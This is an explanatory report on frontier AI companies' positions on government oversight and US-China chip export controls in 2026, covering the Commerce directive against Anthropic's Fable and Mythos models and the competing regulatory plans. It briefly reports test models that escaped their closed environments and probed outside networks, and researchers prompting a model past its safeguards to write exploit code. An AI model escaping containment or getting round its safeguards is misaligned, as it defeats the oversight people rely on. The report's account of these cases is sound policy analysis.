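# What frontier AI developers think of government control of advanced AI and the race with China

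## The companies, the powers governments hold over them, and the events of 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. There are only a few such companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Many aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. The companies' leaders disagree about how far the state should direct, restrain or own this work, and about how the United States should deal with China.

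Government control here means any state power over how companies build, release or use advanced AI. Before 2026, the US government had used this power mainly on chips and hardly at all on models. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and, two weeks later, pressed OpenAI to hold back a third.

### The developers

Five companies develop most of the frontier AI in the United States. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is its best-known voice. He was its chief executive when he published a plan for regulation in July 2026. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI.

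The leading developers in China include DeepSeek, founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng; Moonshot AI, founded by Yang Zhilin, which makes the Kimi models; and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group behind the Qwen models, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has presented its AI strategy. Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the parameters to themselves.

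Developers in both countries depend on compute, meaning the chips and calculations used to train and run a model. Nvidia, an American company led by Jensen Huang, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that no competitor can match. Because so few firms supply the industry, US export rules have a wide effect. A developer short of compute can still partly catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

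### Government powers, from voluntary testing to ownership

The mildest form of control is voluntary testing. In a pre-release review, a government or an outside body tests a model before the public can use it. The main tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the company usually grants access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Testers cannot stop a release under these terms, whatever they find.

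Mandatory review would make the test a condition of release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. An agency would need a law that requires developers to submit their models and lets it delay or block their release. Congress has not passed such a law for AI. China has had similar rules in effect since August 2023. They require many providers of public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state.

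Governments have leverage over AI companies as customers. In a contract, an agency can specify which uses the model must support, how the supplier must protect data and which tests the model must pass. These conditions apply only to companies that want the contract, and those companies can ask for conditions of their own.

Export controls ban the sale of goods, software and technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The Commerce Department imposes them mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The department can act by public rule or by private letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, explains that the department uses an "is-informed" letter to tell one company that it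 now needs a license for activity that the department believes may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before those of other customers. It also lets the government collect information from industry. The Biden administration used this second power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

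A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security. It lets the government exclude the supplier from certain work and limit how other contractors use its products in that work, so a company can lose far more than one contract. The Defense Department gave Anthropic this designation in March 2026 after contract talks broke down, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

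An equity stake gives the government whatever rights it negotiates. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, from June of that year, is a tiny holding but carries vetoes over plant closures and relocation. Commentators call it "soft" nationalization when the state directs a company through contracts, stakes, orders or vetoes without owning it.

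Nationalization in the strict sense means that the state owns the company. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted the government to own an AI developer would therefore need either an act of Congress or owners who were willing to sell.

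This order, from weakest to strongest, reflects the law more than practical effect. In June 2026 a single export-control letter took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within a day, which no minority stake could do.

### US chip export rules from 2022 to 2026

Before 2018, American firms throughout the chip supply chain could sell a range of products in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The Biden administration broke with that policy in October 2022. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, officials blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips, then of the software and machines for making such chips, and then of the components for building the machines. Nvidia made versions for China that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover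 them. The administration added more controls in December 2024. In its last days it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips to almost any country and to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

Under Trump, policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed several times. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 now needed a license, which stopped sales. In July officials promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in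 *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of H200 license applications, which officials had previously presumed they would refuse. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Chips must also pass through an independent laboratory in the United States. Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on similar chips at the same time, according to Covington (2026), another law firm. Because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, sending them through an American laboratory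 makes them imports that the government can tax.

By May 11, 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese developers could also get American compute by renting it from data centers in third countries. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 addresses this. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips" because the administration has used "Super Intelligence" for all AI since September; elsewhere the word keeps its narrower meaning. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies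 headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data center later changes its customers.

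Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licenses, with exceptions, for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the only published export control written for model weights, five months after the department restricted two models by letter.

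Congress is meanwhile close to writing tougher limits into statute. Three bills matter here:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, gives the length of the ban as at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the updated bill as a permanent one.
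- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. As its sponsors introduced it in April, it gave allies 150 days to adopt restrictions like the American ones before Washington would extend its own rules to their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Negotiators have since softened one part: foreign toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, where the earlier text banned such work.
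- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips that go abroad.

All three are still pending. On December 3, 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent they needed agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports. Both chambers must still pass that bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century. In November the administration was offering lawmakers technical advice on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If MATCH becomes law, no later president could lift the existing equipment controls alone, a point that the newsletter ChinaTalk makes in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

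### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The administration chose a lighter approach to the models themselves, at least on paper. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but held off over concerns that it would hamper American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On June 2 he signed a similar order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

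The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development meets the definition, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Those 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the government would see a model earlier than those reports suggest. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out biological weapons and the risk that people lose control of a model.

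Nothing in that section of the order "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials have since cited this clause as a bar on any such requirement, but it means only that the section itself does not create the power. The clause leaves every other statute unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

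On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it shut both models off for everyone. The government did not release the letter, and the fullest public account of it is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce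 Department had sent the letter. Just Security's analysis was that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act. Private letters under that act were common, but none had previously covered all foreigners everywhere.

A report by Amazon researchers led to the directive. They had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreign users could already get from a Chinese model anything the directive kept from them. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has published no technical case to compare them with.

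Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that government should be able to block unsafe models under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. The company argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone and recalled any commercial model over one narrow flaw, new releases would halt across the industry.

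Talks between the company and the department led Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to let Mythos return to a small group of trusted partners on June 26. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and both models came back the next day. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic fell short. The department thus gained a continuing say over models that Anthropic had not yet built, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

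### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the administration its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. In the last week of June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A source told the outlet that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

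OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 partners. It had expected to stagger the release but not to have officials approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the limited launch as a short-term step toward general release. It rejected such limits as a long-term default, saying they keep the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

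Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had a choice. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. *Scoop* (2026), Axios's report on the end of the restrictions, cites a White House official who flatly denied that any permission was needed or given. No report describes a formal order to OpenAI, so the request was probably not legally binding. But Altman received it less than two weeks after the Commerce Department, another arm of the same administration, had shut down a competitor's best product with one letter, so refusing would have carried an obvious risk.

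### The brake and China

Both companies asked for a fixed procedure to replace case-by-case bargaining, and during those same weeks the heads of the three best-known American developers set out what it should look like. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis agree that someone outside the company should test the most powerful models before public release. They disagree about who should have the power to stop a model if the tests go badly. Amodei would give that power to a federal agency, Hassabis to a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, and Altman looks to an international forum led by the United States. Others in the field would go as far as public ownership.

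Developers are also divided over what to do about China. Some would deny it advanced chips to keep an American lead, while others would rather sell to the world so that other countries build on American technology. A third group favors pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development, in a way that others can verify, to gain time for safety work. The two disputes are hard to separate, because a person's view of limits that stop only American companies depends heavily on whether they believe China is racing to overtake those companies.

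## A federal agency with the power to block dangerous models

Anthropic wants Congress to require tests of the most capable models and to let the government stop a release when the results are bad, neither of which is in the executive order of June 2. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 10, 2026, makes the fullest case for this. It compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers design them badly. Amodei's template is the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic (2026) released a more detailed legislative proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, with the essay. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the outside evaluator in that plan cannot block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out.

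### How the June proposal would work

The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Small companies would be exempt, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would still accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own lead. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year because dangerous models may need less compute in future.

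Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a summary of the results with each major release. Every six months, they would publish a report on the overall risk from their models, including any much riskier ones that they use only internally.

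Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also need at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models and publish its own view, including any disagreement with the company. The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the agency could rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

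Anthropic is less definite about the power to block, for which it offers "possible approaches". In the main one, the agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that the models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with safeguards running.

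The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Such limits work only for models a company runs on its own servers, since nobody can withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's proposal is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. A manufacturer must get a new airliner certified before airlines can fly passengers in it. Anthropic asks for "regular" outside evaluation but does not require the evaluation to be finished before a release, so a developer could launch a model before the agency reviews it.

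Lawmakers could add three safeguards against political favoritism. They could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. They could bar it from acting on its own estimate of risk, which would limit it to the four violations. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, with a fast appeal for any developer that objects.

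Covered developers would also have to protect their model weights and training systems from outsiders and their own staff, hire testers to try to break in, and report attempts at distillation. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident, such as the theft of weights, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

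### The threshold of 50 people

The June proposal does not specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe; it refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends the definition in SB 53, a California law. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill with specific thresholds that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

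The draft bill is narrower than the June proposal in two ways. First, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Automated research is therefore no longer a ground for blocking a model. Second, the agency can block a model only if the danger is imminent, whereas the June proposal treated imminence as a reason to let the agency act faster.

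To illustrate the difference, suppose a company with $2 billion in AI revenue trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs roughly 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the threshold. The company's tests show that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The company adds a filter against such requests, publishes the test results and releases the model. An outside evaluator gets past the filter in an afternoon and reports a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

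Under the June proposal, that finding would be enough for the agency to act. If Congress had chosen the court safeguard, the agency would sue and could ask for a temporary limit on the model while the company repaired the filter. Under the October draft, the evaluator and then the judge would have to agree that the danger was imminent. The company could argue that nobody is known to be planning an attack, and if the judge agreed, the model would stay on sale.

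Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticizes the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as too high, and notes that the bill leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. The word "imminent" is probably a bigger obstacle, because it is hard to prove that a disaster is close before anyone has misused the model. A pathogen or an attack on a power grid could easily harm more than 50 people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill represents the June proposals and called them "sensible policies".

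The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state rules only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. By Anthropic's June standard, the draft's rules are too weak to justify overriding the states' rules.

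Amodei took a broader position on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now wants the government to be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release, through "a well-defined administrative process" (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Companies that follow the rules would still be liable for harm they cause (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

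### From transparency to binding rules

Before 2026, Anthropic asked for much less. Amodei explains in the June essay that in 2023 and 2024 the company already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or cause disasters on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

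Anthropic had run into this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. Amodei writes that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, those that matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

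Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results. Lawmakers could later use this evidence to write precise rules. The company backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei called instead for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Semafor reported that he was still recommending transparency rules in January 2026.

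Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Amodei says the model proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy, and that transparency alone is therefore no longer enough.

Mythos Preview is strong evidence for only one of the four risks, cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He had earlier argued that binding law should wait until a risk has taken shape. By that rule, the case for binding law in June was solid for cyberattacks and weaker for the other risks. The case has since grown stronger for loss of control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* mentions test models that escaped their closed environments and probed outside networks.

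### Limits on the state, and a stricter regime later

Amodei does not want the state to have unchecked power over AI either. He worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse illegal ones, whereas a fully automated drone army might not. AI could also work out the intimate details of every citizen's life from data that agencies can already buy legally.

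He proposes four limits on government:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior officers, perhaps through an "off switch" that a judge or legal panel controls.
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies for mass analysis.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses in that case.

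He thinks companies need checks too, because some have grown strong enough to capture a state or act like one, as the East India Company did. Regulation is one check. Another is dividing power within the company, which Anthropic has tried to do through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission.

Amodei also expects the comparison with airplanes to stop fitting at some point, "perhaps relatively soon". He thinks the most powerful systems may then resemble nuclear material that can be made into weapons, and threaten humanity as a whole, which could call for much tougher rules. He gives the example of severe biological risks, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. In June he did not specify those rules, arguing that it was too early to write them.

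Five months later, in his November essay, he had begun to call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of them.

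### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei himself once objected to a plan like this, warning that with a technology moving this fast, it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things", as quoted in Lawfare. An agency that misjudges a model could keep a useful product off the market, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence.

Anthropic's answer is to give the agency a smaller role. Specialists would examine the models, developers would have to explain their reasoning publicly, and the agency would mainly check that the specialists were competent and independent. This responds well to the worry about officials writing detailed technical standards, but it shifts much of the problem to the evaluators. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators "does not yet exist", and proposes public or pooled funding to build one. Under the October draft, developers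 could pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Auditors in other industries work on similar terms and still have a reason to keep their clients happy.

The June directive against Fable and Mythos may be an example of the problem. Amodei said the government's concern was vague and came from a misunderstanding, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether he was right without seeing the government's technical case. Under Anthropic's plan, they could at least read an evaluator's public report.

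### Whether an administration could turn the power on its critics

Anthropic has reason to take this danger seriously. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September, so the matter is unsettled. The June directive relied on a different power, export control law. An administration willing to use such laws against a company it dislikes could use a law written for AI in the same way.

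Anthropic replies by pointing to the safeguards in its proposal, and the June directive is a fair test of them. The Commerce Department acted against one company on its own view of the risk, without going to court or giving details. If Congress had adopted all three safeguards, the department would have needed a listed violation, a judge's approval and, usually, an evaluator's finding. It would also have had to explain why it left alone other models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same thing.

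But a new law would not by itself remove the old powers. The October draft, which would put Commerce in charge, tries to solve this by forbidding any other department, agency or official to suspend a model. The June letter, however, came from Commerce, and it formally restricted foreigners' access instead of suspending the models. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls on models, Commerce might be able to send another such letter without going before a judge.

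Safeguards against abuse also make the power to block models slower and weaker. In July, Senate negotiators were close to agreeing on their own AI bill when Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. A company has good reason to object if it fears political attacks or if it doesn't want its products blocked, and the objection looks the same in both cases.

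Courts also offer less protection against selective enforcement than against weak cases. A judge can dismiss a weak claim against a disfavored company but cannot make the agency sue a favored one whose model is just as dangerous. Published evaluations would make this favoritism easier to see. Amodei's strongest argument is that the government already blocks models without any of these protections.

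## An industry-funded standards body, an international forum and a voluntary accord

Amodei's agency needs an act of Congress, but two plans put forward in July 2026 could start without one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led international forum. Neither exists yet. In September, the companies and the White House agreed on a short voluntary accord that commits developers to less than either plan would.

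### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that AGI is probably only a few years away and that developers are caught in a commercial and geopolitical race that moves faster than anyone's understanding of the technology. He published the essay on July 14, after months of briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials. He hoped the standards body he proposed would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

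The body would first decide which models to test by choosing benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and setting thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Anthropic's proposal starts from training compute instead, which a developer can work out before training begins, while benchmark scores are available only once the model exists. But a compute threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with little compute, which benchmarks would catch. A developer could try to avoid the tests by making its model score badly, but Hassabis expects companies to want the label, which he told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset".

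Industry would provide most of the standards body's funding. Hassabis wants a budget large enough to hire world-class researchers and pay for the compute for large-scale testing. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

The tests would check for signs of deception, attempts to get around safety guardrails, and dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security matters. At first the body would write the tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write them alone and keep them from the developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every three months to begin with.

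Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could submit a model a week before launch and still comply, although *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as a minimum. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

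Hassabis does not give a date for this change or say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn that he understands the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one.

If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. This is the least developed part of Hassabis's plan, and he gives it half a sentence. While membership is voluntary, the body could only ask developers to slow down. Once the test is mandatory, the body could hold back releases by failing models, but companies could still train stronger models and use them internally.

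### Where the comparison with FINRA holds and fails

Hassabis's model for a standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for the roughly 3,000 American brokerage firms that fund it. Firms generally have to join to sell securities to the public, and FINRA can inspect, fine and expel its members. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

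The comparison makes most sense as an argument about hiring experts. AI companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models and pay more than the government can, so an industry-funded body has a better chance of hiring them. The plan also suited the politics of the time. The Trump administration had ruled out a licensing system, and Kahn judged that it was most likely to approve a body that was at arm's length from government, started out voluntary and cost taxpayers nothing. Musk called the plan a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes regulation of technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

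FINRA's record is less encouraging. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, once its head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that it labeled none in the first year, when at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

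The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few companies. No single brokerage pays for much of FINRA, but five or six developers would pay for nearly all of an AI body, and each could seriously harm it by leaving. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

They also describe problems that FINRA never had to solve. Someone who tests whether a model can design a weapon might turn up national security secrets, which FINRA's inspectors do not. A body with early access to every company's unreleased models would be one of the world's top targets for spies. The science of testing AI is also young, whereas brokerage inspectors can check a firm's accounts against settled rules. Benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near the top, and a certificate can go out of date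 when the developer changes the model.

Nguyen and colleagues would not let industry fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record would run the evaluations. Funding agreements would last several years and guarantee access to models, including those used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or access. The standards body would certify a developer's safety processes and continuous monitoring rather than rely on a single test result, because the model will soon change.

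The SEC's authority over self-regulators comes from securities law, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an AI standards body could keep a model off the US market. The mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan therefore needs legislation almost as much as Amodei's agency does.

### Altman's international forum

Altman set out his plan in the Financial Times on July 1, two weeks after he, Hassabis and other executives met G7 leaders in France. He called for a US-led forum where governments and independent experts would agree on standards and give impartial analysis of what models can do. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he said the forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He also wanted it to govern developers and protect them from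 commercial pressure to race unsafely.

Altman has favored some kind of outside authority since 2023. That May, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to issue and revoke licenses for AI models above a certain level of capability. Less than a week later, he and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This new authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. By May 2025 he opposed part of this, warning another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

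The 2026 forum still uses the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. But its main tool is access, much as the nuclear system offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for accepting inspections. Altman argues that rivals can agree on rules for a dangerous technology, because the United States and the Soviet Union supported the IAEA even while they were building up their arsenals.

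AI development is much harder to inspect than uranium enrichment, which takes large plants and leaves material that inspectors can measure. Developers train models inside data centers that outsiders can barely see into, so a country could accept the forum's standards and break them in secret. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that the G7 should accept the companies' offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement could be enforced, SiliconANGLE reports.

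The offer of access is also worth less as other countries' models improve. In the same month as the op-ed, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the best American models. A government that can download a model like that for free has less reason to accept an American-led forum's rules.

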